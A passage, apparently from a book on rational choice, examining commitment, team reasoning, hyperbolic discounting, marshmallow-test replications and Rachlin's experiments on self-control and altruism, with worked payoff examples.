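Eva's difficulty is that Jonas can predict what she will do. Gauthier, in *Morals by agreement*, uses this kind of predictability to argue for keeping agreements. Economists usually identify rationality with maximising one's own utility, so he asks how it could be rational to limit the pursuit of one's own interest. He answers that a person should choose the disposition that best serves her interests, rather than judge each act separately. A straightforward maximiser defects whenever defecting benefits her. A constrained maximiser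 cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which disposition they have.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5 each, 2 each, or 6 and 1, shows when constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. In all other meetings, both defect and get 2 points.

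A constrained maximiser gains 3 points over mutual defection when she cooperates with another and loses 1 when somebody exploits her. On average she earns

2 + 3*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gains 4 points whenever he exploits a constrained one, so on average he earns

2 + 4*rq*.

Constraint pays better when 3*rp* is greater than (1 − *r*)*q* + 4*rq*, which simplifies to *q*(1 + 3*r*). Dividing both sides by 3*rq* gives

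*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(3*r*).

For constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward maximisers when each make up half the population, recognition must be more than about 1.7 times as likely as exploitation. The required ratio rises to about 4.3 if only one person in ten is constrained, and it stays above 1.3 even if almost everyone is. Suppose the probability of recognition, *p*, is 0.6 and the probability of exploitation, *q*, is 0.3. When half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers average 2.75 points and straightforward maximisers 2.6. When a fifth is constrained, constrained maximisers average only 2.12 points and straightforward maximisers 2.24.

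The calculation treats *r* as fixed while one person chooses her disposition. Franssen (1994) objects in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the argument may therefore apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing, *r* depends on what they choose. In a population of defectors, a lone constrained maximiser has no one to cooperate with and occasionally gets exploited, so none of the defectors has a reason to change.

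Franssen also improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when one constrained maximiser recognises another and cooperates, but the other misjudges her and defects. With the payoffs used here, such accidents would help constrained maximisers on average, because the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 1, an average of 3.5, while mutual defection brings each only 2.

Another objection is that a constrained maximiser whose partner is about to cooperate would still earn 6 by defecting and only 5 by cooperating. Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. Parfit disagreed, arguing that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. Both can accept that the disposition benefits the person who has it, which is what matters most for explaining behaviour. A woman may have become trustworthy because trustworthy people get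 more offers of cooperation, even if she is not thinking of her own advantage when she keeps a promise.

### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued that economists overlook this sort of person. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument depends on separating the motives of narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's example of torture. If learning that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, but if you feel no worse off and still think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment.

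The traveller could tip from either motive. If the thought of the waiter's low pay would spoil her evening, tipping makes her better off, and a hedonist can explain it. But suppose she would have forgotten him by the time she reached her hotel and would have enjoyed spending the money on something else. If she tips because she thinks it wrong to leave him underpaid, she has chosen the option that is worse for her. When a person acts from commitment in this way, we cannot infer her welfare from her choices.

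Sen later made the stronger claim that people sometimes act on something other than their own goals, even if those goals include the welfare of others. In *Conclusion*, Peacock connects this claim with Sen's idea of an "as-if" ranking. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma care only about their own points but follow a moral rule and act as if they liked mutual cooperation best. Each gets 5 points instead of the 2 they would get if both defected, so both do better by their real preferences. An economist who inferred their preferences from their choices would mistake the as-if ranking for their real one and wrongly conclude that they did not want the sixth point they could have gained by defecting while the other cooperated.

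The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that anyone who acts intentionally must in some sense have made the goal her own. Sen replied with the case of an airline passenger who lowers his window blind because his neighbour wants to play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and does not want to promote it, but he does not think it is his business to interfere. Pettit could answer that the passenger's goal is to be considerate. That description seems fair, but being considerate is a different goal from his own comfort, so the example counts against egoism even if Pettit is right about goals.

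### Team reasoning and the Hi-Lo game

Other theorists keep the idea of maximisation but change who is maximising. According to Gold's *Team Reasoning*, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning to deal with games that puzzle game theorists but not ordinary players. In the simplest of these, Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without communicating.

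| | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses High** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Player chooses Low** | 0 each | 1 each |

Almost everyone in experiments chooses High, but standard game theory does not give them a reason to. High is better for a player only if her partner is likely enough to choose it. He has a reason to choose it only if he expects her to, and she is still trying to decide whether she should. Both choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium.

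Concern for the partner does not solve the player's problem, because putting a weight of *w* on the partner's points only multiplies every number in the table by 1 + *w*. Gold and Colman conclude that the players need to ask a different question. An individual reasoner asks what she should do, given what she expects of her partner, whereas a team reasoner asks what the two of them should do. The team reasoner sees that both choosing High is best for the pair, so she chooses High.

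Team reasoners can also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If the team's payoff is the sum of the players' points, it gets 10 when both cooperate, 7 when one does and 4 when neither does. Bacharach's team reasoner therefore cooperates even if she is certain that her partner will defect, because the team then gets 7 points instead of 4, although she gets only 1. Sugden thought that people reason as a team only for mutual benefit, and only when they have reason to believe that others will too, so his team reasoner would defect in this case.

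Gold and Colman also claim that concern for others is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because equal concern for both players turns it into a Hi-Lo game. This is not true of the payoffs used here, because cooperating is better whatever the partner does once *w* is above one quarter. It is not true of their own example either. The payoffs there total 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each player who cooperates raises the total. Hi-Lo is therefore better evidence than the prisoner's dilemma that team reasoning adds something to social preferences.

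The theory also applies to prudence. Gold and Colman point out that economists who study choice over time sometimes model a person as a sequence of momentary selves with different preferences. The worker in January and the same worker at seventy are then like two players in a game, and when he asks what would be best over his whole life, he is reasoning as a member of a team. Bacharach thought that whether people identify with a group depends on how they see the situation, while Sugden thought they could choose to. Neither thought people could settle whether to identify with a group by working out the best means to their goals, because they would first have to know whose goals to count.

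### Adding the reasons to the utilities

A defender of maximisation can reply to all these arguments by changing the utilities. Suppose the woman offered the toxin would hate abandoning a plan more than being ill for a day. She will then drink the toxin, so she can intend to drink it and gets the million. Kavka allows that a few people may be like this and take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. But we can check whether someone has this trait, because a person who hates changing her plans that much should also go ahead with a planned picnic in pouring rain.

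Eva would help Jonas if breaking her word were worse for her than losing a day. The utility added for keeping her word might represent dread of guilt, which forgetting the promise would also relieve, or a belief that she owes him a day's work, which forgetting would not satisfy. Giving the committed traveller a higher utility for tipping saves the representation claim but risks making it empty. It does not save the motivational claim, because the number no longer measures anything she gets out of tipping.

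In Hi-Lo, changing the utilities leads to a false prediction. Suppose each player assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome where both choose High and 0 to every other outcome. High is then never worse than Low, so they have a reason to choose it. But if a player with these utilities learned that her partner had already chosen Low, she would be indifferent between matching him, which earns a point, and choosing High, which earns nothing. Real players would surely choose Low. If we change the utilities again so that she prefers to match him, both choosing Low becomes an equilibrium in which each would lose by switching alone, and the original problem returns.

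A better reply for the maximiser is that players choose High because of what they believe about each other. A player who assumes that her partner is choosing at random will choose High, because it earns her 1 point on average and Low earns half a point. A player who expects her partner to reason like this will choose High too. Gold and Colman report experiments in which the first pattern of reasoning was the most common and the second was the next most common, although they also cite experiments that support team reasoning. Gold and Colman object that these players often have false beliefs about each other. This means that the players are not perfectly rational, but it is no reason to think that real people reason differently.

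## Studies of waiting and self-control

The worker's discount factor of 0.95 was an assumption. Psychologists and economists estimate discount factors by offering people choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In this section, "reward" means the money, food or other goods a person receives, and its value is a number that researchers infer from choices.

### Measuring discounting

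*Pediatric Obesity* describes a typical procedure. A researcher asks someone to imagine a choice between $10 now and $100 later, and then changes the immediate amount until she switches to it. The amount at which she switches is her indifference point. If she switches at $40 when the $100 is three days away, then $100 in three days is worth $40 to her today. Researchers usually fit such answers with a hyperbolic formula,

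*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where *V* is the present value of a reward, *A* its amount and *D* its delay. The constant *k* is larger for more impatient people. In this case 40 = 100/(1 + 3*k*), so *k* is 0.5 per day, which is far steeper than most adults' discounting of money but makes the arithmetic easy.

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* shows that, under this formula, value falls with delay at a rate of *k*/(1 + *kD*). This woman's rate is 50 per cent a day at first but only about 8 per cent a day for a reward ten days away, whereas an exponential discounter's rate stays constant.

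We cannot tell the two curves apart from one indifference point. The worker's €215 for €1,000 in thirty years fits an exponential curve with a yearly factor of 0.95 just as well as a hyperbola with a *k* of 0.12 per year. We would have to ask him about other delays. For €1,000 in ten years, the exponential curve predicts that he would give up about €600 today, and the hyperbola about €450.

### Preferences that reverse

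Suppose the woman with a *k* of 0.5 can have 50 now or 100 in three days. The 50 is worth 50 to her and the 100 is worth 40, so she takes the 50. If she considers the same choice ten days ahead, the 50 is worth 50/6, or 8.3, and the 100 is worth 100/7.5, or 13.3. She therefore plans to wait for the 100, but when the day comes she takes the 50.

In 1995, Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein tested for such reversals with real rewards. As they shortened the delay to both rewards, 34 of their 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* calls the reversal well documented. In many experiments, however, participants make their choices about near and distant rewards on the same day, so the results do not show whether people abandon a plan when the time comes to carry it out.

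In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested whether students would stick to their plans for dividing tedious work, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. The students chose once in advance and again on the first date, when they assigned about 9 per cent less work to that day than they had planned. The same students showed hardly any such shift with money. Money is a poor test of impatience in one respect, because someone who receives it today need not spend it today, whereas the work was unpleasant as soon as the students did it. When the experimenters offered to make the advance decision more likely to count, 59 per cent accepted, although few would pay for it. Those who accepted seem to have expected their preferences to change.

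### Whether the curve is really hyperbolic

Hyperbolic curves often fit people's choices between sooner and later rewards well. *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* compared hyperbolic and exponential curves in people with and without insula damage, and the hyperbolic curve fitted better in every group. But Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, acknowledges that exponential curves better fitted the financial choices of about half the individual adults researchers studied. He thinks these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate. This may be true, but the theory then fits both adults who reverse their preferences and adults who do not, so it needs separate evidence about how people change.

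*It will be worth it, in the end* shows that quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which many economists use, predicts the same preference reversals as true hyperbolic discounting. In the quasi-hyperbolic version, every delayed reward loses a fixed share of its value for not being immediate, and the remaining value declines exponentially with delay. Other theorists keep exponential discounting but add a "hot" value, which comes from an aroused appetite and declines quickly with delay. This would explain why people give in to cake that is in front of them. It is less helpful with money because, as Ainslie points out, people can be impulsive about payments that are months away, when their appetites are unlikely to be aroused.

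People may also mind the uncertainty that comes with delay more than the delay itself. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes a long debate about which of the two is more basic. In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that uncertainty alone can produce an exactly hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose the woman doesn't mind waiting, but thinks that something might happen to the reward in the meantime. If she knew the daily risk, she would discount exponentially. If she doesn't know it, she has to average over the possible risks, and at long delays most of that average comes from the cases where the risk is low, because in the others the reward has probably been lost. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the average chance that the reward survives a delay *D* is 1/(1 + *kD*).

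This woman would give the same answers as the impatient one in a single session, but she would behave differently later. Suppose she plans ten days ahead to wait for the 100, and ten days later both rewards are still available. She should conclude that the risk is probably lower than she had feared. Her *k* falls from 0.5 to about 0.08, so the 100 in three days is now worth 80 to her, and she still prefers it to the 50. A hyperbolic curve measured on one day therefore doesn't show that someone will abandon her plans.

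In replies published with Ainslie's 2021 article, Don Ross and André Hofmeyr suggested that risk might explain hyperbolic discounting. Ainslie answered that animals discount hyperbolically even over delays of seconds in repeated trials, and that people do so for hypothetical rewards they are told are certain. The animal evidence is stronger, since people told that a payment is certain may not quite believe it.

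### Bundling several choices together

Ainslie's most original claim is that a hyperbolic discounter becomes more patient when she chooses for many occasions at once. Suppose the woman faces the choice between 50 and 100 every ten days, starting today, and must take either the sooner reward every time or the later one every time.

| Days until the 50 | Value today of the 50 | Value today of the 100, three days later | Running total, sooner | Running total, later |
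|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| **10** | 8.3 | 13.3 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| **20** | 4.5 | 8.0 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| **30** | 3.1 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

The sooner rewards are still worth more over three choices, at 62.9 to 61.3, but the later ones are worth more over four, at 67.0 to 66.0. She is as impatient as before, but the distant choices, in which she prefers to wait, now outweigh the immediate one.

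Bundling does not change an exponential discounter's choice. Suppose a man also values 100 in three days at 40, but discounts at a constant rate. Ten more days of delay reduce each reward to about 4.7 per cent of its earlier value, so the second pair is worth 2.4 and 1.9 to him. The sooner reward is worth a quarter more than the later one in every pair, so the sooner series is worth a quarter more in total, however many pairs are added. Over four choices, the sooner rewards total 52.5 and the later ones 42.0.

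In experiments published in 2001, Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards, either one choice at a time or as a linked series. Linking the choices made the students more patient. Ainslie and Haslam (2002), in *Altruism is a primary impulse, not a discipline*, called this good evidence for hyperbolic discounting, because linking should have had no effect on exponential discounters. By 2021, Ainslie was more cautious, describing the results with short series and small rewards as not dramatic.

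### Bargaining with later selves

Outside an experiment, nobody makes the woman choose for all four occasions together. Today she would most like to take the 50 now and wait on the other three occasions, a plan worth 77.0 to her, compared with 67.0 for waiting every time. In ten days she will be in the same position and will again want to make just one exception, so if she always does what looks best at the time, she will never wait.

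Ainslie proposes that the person treats today's choice as a test case. If she gives in now, she will expect to give in next time too, and will lose confidence in her plan. Her successive selves are then like players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each tempted to take the 50 but better off if they all wait. Ainslie calls an intention kept for this reason "resolve" and distinguishes it from suppression, in which a person keeps her mind off the temptation or refuses to reconsider.

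Waiting today reduces the present value of her rewards by 10. Waiting on all three later occasions, instead of giving in each time, is worth 11.0 to her today. Waiting now is therefore worthwhile only if the precedent raises her chance of waiting on each later occasion by more than 91 percentage points. With nine later occasions, the gain is 19.7, and an increase of about 51 points is enough. This may be why people usually resolve to give up smoking for good rather than for a month.

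Ainslie supports the theory with a thought experiment from John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she sees no point in refusing. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, one last cigarette seems harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only if her future is in doubt, and Ainslie concludes that this cigarette matters because of the precedent it sets. Some smokers might still refuse, perhaps because they dislike being ruled by a craving, but most of us can recognise the reasoning.

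The behavioural evidence is more mixed. Ainslie cites findings that Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath have no urge to smoke that day, despite strong urges on other days. This fits the idea that following a rule stops being a struggle once someone is certain to keep it, although their community also helps to enforce this rule. In another study, people with alcoholism reported craving after they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had. Ainslie takes this as a sign that a lapse does harm by changing what people expect of themselves.

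The one experiment that tried to observe such expectations directly found little evidence of them. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart and predicted how much they would do each time. They showed little awareness that their behaviour on the first occasion was a guide to their behaviour on the second. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their plans as resolutions.

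Sam Maglio and Hal Hershfield objected in the 2021 exchange that a future self cannot retaliate against a past one. Ainslie accepted that this makes the situation different from an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but argued that retaliation is unnecessary. In a game he devised, people in a room chose in turn between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everyone. With thirty players, each would earn $3 if all chose the ten cents and $1 if all took the dollar. A player who cares only about her own money has reason to choose the ten cents only if she expects later players to do the same in response.

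Ainslie's explanation also differs from Howard Rachlin's theory that whole patterns of behaviour are rewarding in themselves. Ainslie and Haslam point out that a recovering alcoholic who worries only about breaking his pattern of sobriety should welcome a drink if he has an excuse so good that the drink would set no precedent.

Other critics in the 2021 exchange questioned how useful willpower is. According to *Willpower is overrated*, by Michael Inzlicht and Malte Friese, people in one study of daily life succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts to resist temptation. Inzlicht and Friese argue that the people who best meet their goals rely on routines and good habits. Ainslie responds that such habits are resolve that has succeeded and no longer involves a struggle. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, agree that these effortless cases are habits, but for that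 reason would not call them resolve.

Part of this dispute is about words, but Ainslie's view makes a testable prediction. He says a woman who jogs every morning can miss a day because of a storm without harming the habit, but missing a day because she didn't feel like running puts it in danger. If repetition alone sustained her jogging, the reason for a missed day should make no difference.

Harris (2021), in *Weighting on waiting*, proposes instead that people evaluate attributes such as money and time separately, and that good choices depend on how much weight each gets. On this view, the woman could come to wait by paying more attention to the difference between 50 and 100, without fighting an urge or setting a precedent. Walter Veit and David Spurrett suggest that people first learned resolve from each other, as they exchanged goods over time and neighbours reminded them of their debts.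 Ainslie finds this plausible, but notes that Robinson Crusoe could ration his seed grain without anyone to trade with.

### Imagining the future

If impatience came from a fixed *k*, thinking about the future should not affect it. In 2010, Jan Peters and Christian Büchel asked people about events they had planned for the coming months, then offered them choices between €20 at once and larger amounts later. Sometimes a few words on the screen reminded them of a plan, such as a holiday, for the day the later money would arrive. Participants chose the later money more often when they saw these reminders.

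Hershfield and colleagues tried a more direct method in 2011. Some participants saw themselves aged to about seventy in a virtual mirror, while others saw themselves as they were. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 between four uses. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 for the others. The difference is large, but the money was not real, and participants who had seen their older selves may have guessed what result the experimenters hoped for.

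The effect is harder to explain this way when the comparison group does something equally vivid. In 2016, Jeffrey Stein and colleagues had some smokers imagine future events and others recall recent ones. Those who imagined the future discounted less, and smoked less when the experimenters gave them the opportunity.

The wording of a choice can make people more patient. Ainslie describes experiments in which researchers stated when each option would pay nothing, as in "$5 today and nothing next month, or nothing today and $8 next month". People chose the later reward more often than when the choice was worded as "$5 today or $8 next month", although the amounts and delays were the same.

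People can also be prudent without imagining the future. Ainslie mentions people whose self-control is rigid even though they imagine future events less fully than others. A worker may save for his pension because he pictures himself at seventy, or just because he follows a rule of putting in a tenth of every wage.

### Children and marshmallows

From the late 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel gave children at a nursery school on the Stanford campus a choice. They could have a small treat at any time by ringing a bell, or a better one if they waited until the experimenter came back, which took up to fifteen minutes. In an experiment that Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen published in 1970, the children waited more than eleven minutes on average when both treats were out of sight, but less than six when they could see either one. Mischel also found that children waited longer if he suggested something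 pleasant for them to think about. How long they waited therefore depended on where they directed their attention as well as on how much they wanted the treats.

The task became famous when Mischel's team contacted the same children as teenagers. In a 1990 paper, the team reported that those who had waited longer scored higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, with correlations of 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for mathematics. These figures came from only 35 children, most of them from academic families.

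In 2018, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated the analysis with 918 children from ten parts of the United States. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the famous 'Marshmallow test' may be wrong about what makes successful children* (2018), they concentrated on children whose mothers had not completed college, because this group was closer to the general population. How long children waited at age four and a half still predicted their achievement at fifteen, but the correlation was about half as large as in Mischel's studies. It shrank by two thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, home life and early ability. Most of the remaining correlation came from the difference between children who gave in within twenty seconds and everyone else, which looks more like a difference in impulsiveness than in long-term prudence.

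A 2024 follow-up, with Watts among its authors, traced 702 of the children to the age of 26. The researchers registered their main analysis before seeing the results. They examined nine outcomes, including education, earnings, debt, depression, drug use and trouble with the police. Waiting time correlated at 0.17 with education and −0.17 with body mass index, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in each, and did not predict the other seven outcomes. When the researchers adjusted for demographic background, the association with education fell to 0.04. The association with body mass index was no longer statistically significant when they also adjusted for the early home environment.

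The children in Mischel's own studies gave a similar result. He helped follow them into their forties, and UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* reports that their waiting times did not predict about a dozen outcomes, including net worth, smoking, exercise and high-interest debt. The group was unusually wealthy, with an average net worth of $1.8 million, which may have hidden some effects.

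Self-control in childhood may still matter, because broader measures of it predict adult health, income and crime, both in a large New Zealand study and in the sample that Watts used. These measures combine reports of children's attention and behaviour over several years, and a single wait of a few minutes is a poor measure by comparison. The children in Watts's sample also had to wait only seven minutes, and more than half succeeded, so the task could not distinguish between the most patient children. Controlling for early ability and behaviour may also remove some of the effect of self-control, if self-control helped to produce them.

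### Patience, trust and the meaning of *k*

Discounting cannot explain why children in Mischel's task often wait for a while and then give up. Suppose a girl knows that two marshmallows will arrive in fifteen minutes and prefers them to one now. After ten minutes, the two marshmallows are only five minutes away and worth more to her than before, while the single marshmallow is worth the same. With any fixed *k*, she should be keener to wait than she was at the start. But children in the actual task do not know how long the experimenter will be away. A girl who has waited ten minutes may reasonably begin to suspect that it will be much longer, or she may have run out of ways to distract herself.

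A child may also doubt that the second marshmallow is coming. In 2013, Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested this with 28 children aged three to five. Before the marshmallow task, each child did an art project with an adult, who promised to fetch better crayons and later better stickers. The adult kept both promises to half the children, but returned to the others both times with an apology that there were none. The children then waited up to fifteen minutes for a second marshmallow. Those with the reliable adult waited twelve minutes on average, and nine of the fourteen lasted the full fifteen. Those with the unreliable adult waited three minutes on average, and only one of the fourteen lasted.

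The sample was small, but the difference was very large, and the experimenters had assigned the children to the two adults at random. Giving up early was sensible for a child who distrusted the adult. If two marshmallows in fifteen minutes would be worth 1.6 times as much to her as one now, she should wait only if she thinks she has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of getting them. A researcher who assumed that she believed the promise would attribute her choice to a high discount rate, *k*, rather than to distrust.

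Custom also affects how long children wait. Kaichi Yanaoka and colleagues reported in 2022 that children in Kyoto waited much longer for food than for a wrapped gift, while children in Boulder, Colorado, did the opposite. Japanese children are used to waiting until everyone has been served before they eat, and American children are used to leaving presents unopened. A single discount rate *k* could not describe how a child in either city waits for both food and gifts.

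Children will also wait for each other. In 2020, Rebecca Koomen and colleagues gave more than 200 five- and six-year-olds in Germany and Kenya a biscuit each, and promised a second one for waiting. For some, the second biscuit depended only on their own waiting. Others worked in pairs and got it only if both partners waited. More children waited in pairs, even though their partner might not. A child who wanted only biscuits had less reason to wait in a pair, so the children in pairs may have waited more often because they felt an obligation to their partner or feared being blamed.

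A fitted *k* is still useful for prediction. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* notes that discount rates correlate with many unhealthy behaviours. But if our only evidence that a man has a high *k* is that he spends his money at once, we cannot explain his spending by his *k*. To explain it, we have to find out whether he distrusts the pension fund, never thinks about being old, cannot keep to his plans or does not care what happens to him at seventy. Any of these could produce the same *k*, and they need different remedies.

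A low *k* does not always mean good self-control either. A miser who has to force himself to take a holiday is resisting the temptation to save when he chooses the immediate pleasure.

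## Experiments on self-control and altruism as rewarded patterns of behaviour

In 2002 the psychologist Howard Rachlin proposed that people learn to help strangers the same way they learn to stop drinking. A woman trying to stay sober gains almost nothing by refusing one drink, because she would have enjoyed it and it would have done her little harm. She benefits only if she keeps refusing for months. Rachlin thought that a single act of helping might likewise never benefit the helper, but that a life with many such acts is better for her than a selfish one.

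In this section, "reward" means money, points or food in the experiments, and reinforcement in Rachlin's theory. "Altruism" has the meaning Rachlin gave it as a behaviourist, which makes no reference to inner motives.

### Three conditions for an altruistic act

Rachlin's main example is a woman who runs into a burning building to save someone else's child. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a later reward that makes up for the risk. If the child's parents had promised her ten million dollars over the next ten years, she would be no more altruistic than a bank that makes a loan. He also sees no need for an inherited mechanism for altruism in general, though he allows that such mechanisms may explain why parents protect their own children. In his view, she runs in because the act belongs to a pattern of behaviour she values so highly that she would risk dying rather than break it.

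His definition compares a brief activity with a longer one that lasts *n* times as long. An act is altruistic if it meets three conditions:

1. The person prefers the whole of the longer activity to *n* repetitions of the brief one.
2. She prefers the brief activity to an equally short part of the longer one.
3. A group benefits more if she chooses that part of the longer activity than if she chooses the brief one.

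Suppose a man would rather coach a children's football team every Saturday for a year than spend all those Saturdays in bed, but on any given Saturday he would rather stay in bed. His preferences meet the first two conditions, which by themselves define a problem of self-control, so every altruistic act under this definition is also an act of self-control. Getting up to coach is altruistic because it also benefits the children.

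The first two conditions can both hold only if a pattern is worth more than its parts taken one at a time. Rachlin compares this to hearing a sixty-minute symphony on a recording that lacks the last three minutes. He says the missing ending would ruin the whole performance for him, whereas he would lose only a twentieth of his enjoyment if it were spread evenly over the hour.

### The lecture game and the primrose path

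At lectures, Rachlin handed cards to ten people in the audience and asked each to write X or Y without showing anyone. In imaginary money, Y paid $100 times the number of people who chose Y, and X paid the same amount plus $300.

| Others who choose Y | Payment for choosing Y | Payment for choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | $100 | $300 |
| **Four** | $500 | $700 |
| **All nine** | $1,000 | $1,200 |

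Anyone who switches from Y to X gains the $300 bonus but loses $100 because there is one fewer Y, so X always pays the chooser $200 more. But the ten players get $1,000 each if they all choose Y and only $300 each if they all choose X. About half the players chose Y, whether they were Japanese psychologists or Italian economists. Rachlin reports that many people also chose Y when they played for smaller sums of real money in his laboratory, and that it mattered more then whether he stressed the group's benefit or the individual's.

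The choices were anonymous, so nobody could thank or repay a player for choosing Y. Rachlin concluded that these players treated the game as part of a lifelong pattern that includes voting, tipping and not dropping litter. David Sloan Wilson and a colleague suggested instead that benefits to others can reinforce behaviour just as benefits to oneself do. Rachlin found it unlikely that players valued an extra $100 for each of the others more than $200 for themselves. But there are nine others, so choosing Y gives them $900. A player who values a dollar for someone else at more than about 22 cents for herself does better by choosing Y. That is slightly less concern than a player needed in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so the lecture game does not favour Rachlin's explanation over simple concern for others.

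In the "primrose path" task, one person repeatedly chooses between X and Y. Y earns her as many points as the number of Ys among her last ten choices, and X earns three points more than that number. Always choosing Y earns 10 points each time, while always choosing X earns 3. If the last ten choices include the current one, a person who has been choosing Y can gain two points by switching to X once, for a total of 12, but she then gets one point less on each of the next nine choices. In the lecture game, a player who switches to X gains $200 and costs nine other people $100 each.

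Rachlin used the task as a model of alcoholism. A third glass of wine makes tonight's dinner more enjoyable, but drinking that much every night makes all the drinker's evenings slightly worse. If she keeps increasing the amount, she ends up drinking mainly to avoid the misery of stopping. Participants in the experiments, who usually did not know the rules, mixed Xs and Ys and did not settle on either.

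The two tasks have the same arithmetic, but in the primrose path the person who chooses X also bears the later losses. If she understands the rules and wants points, she should choose Y until the session is nearly over, even if she does not value the pattern for its own sake. A selfish player who understands the lecture game should choose X.

The philosopher Peter Danielson showed why this difference matters by simulating a simple learner that tried out runs of identical choices, such as three Xs or three Ys, and kept whichever earned more. It escaped the primrose path if the runs were long enough. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to cooperate with a partner who played tit-for-tat and to defect against one who always defected. When two of these learners met, they cooperated only about half the time, depending on which runs they tried together. Choosing in patterns therefore reliably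 produced cooperation only with a partner who reciprocated. Rachlin answered, correctly, that people also help when nobody can reciprocate, as when they carry a sweet wrapper for several streets to find a bin. Danielson's learner would not do this, because it kept only the patterns that earned it more.

### Pigeons and grouped choices

Rachlin's experiments on commitment began with pigeons. He and Leonard Green let them choose in advance between two future situations. In one, they could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one. The other was the same, except that a punishment followed the small reward. The pigeons preferred the situation with the punishment, which would later keep them from taking the small reward.

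In another experiment, the pigeons had to peck a lit button rapidly a fixed number of times to get the larger reward, and the experimenters offered the small reward partway through. The more pecks a pigeon had made, the more likely it was to carry on. Rachlin calls this soft commitment, because nothing prevents the pigeon from stopping but it finds the run of pecks hard to interrupt. He thinks that, for the same reason, a man who has refused a hundred drinks is safer than a man who has refused one. However, a pigeon that has nearly finished may also be closer to the larger reward, and ordinary discounting would then predict the same result.

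Rachlin and a colleague gave people a primrose-path task with the choices grouped in threes. People chose Y more often than when the choices were evenly spaced. Those who chose Y first were more likely than average to choose it second, and those who chose it both times were more likely still to choose it a third time. In another study, his laboratory grouped rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in fours and found the same two results for cooperation with a partner who played tit-for-tat.

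The probabilities could rise like this without soft commitment, although the pattern resembles it. Suppose half the participants always choose Y and the other half choose it 40 per cent of the time, whatever they did before. Then 70 per cent choose Y first. Of those, 83 per cent choose it again, and of those who have chosen it twice, 92 per cent choose it a third time. The probability rises because people who always choose Y make up a growing share of those who have chosen it every time so far, not because anyone has become more committed.

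This problem does not affect the comparison between grouped and evenly spaced choices, which is the better evidence that patterns matter. But grouping might work by helping people notice how one choice affects the next, or by leading them to add up the rewards for several choices, as in Ainslie's account of bundling. Neither explanation requires completing a group of three to be rewarding in itself.

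### Playing against a computer or a supposed person

In a study by Forest Baker and Rachlin, students at Stony Brook University played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer. The computer played a looser version of tit-for-tat with two groups, and a looser version of win-stay, lose-shift, which Rachlin calls Pavlov, with two others. When the strict strategy would have cooperated, the looser version raised the computer's chance of cooperating by 25 percentage points, and when the strict strategy would have defected, it lowered that chance by the same amount. For each strategy, one group saw a spinner on the screen and knew that it determined the computer's choices. The other group believed they were playing against a person and saw that person's supposed payoffs.

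By the last fifteen rounds, the students who knew they faced a computer were cooperating more with tit-for-tat than with Pavlov, while those who thought they faced a person were cooperating more with Pavlov.

The payoffs can explain what the first group of students did. With the payoffs used earlier and the strict versions of the strategies, steady cooperation earns 5 points a round against both tit-for-tat and Pavlov. Steady defection earns about 2 against tit-for-tat but 4 against Pavlov, which goes back to cooperating after every second defection. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore loses fewer points against Pavlov. But the students who thought they faced a person did the opposite with the same payoffs.

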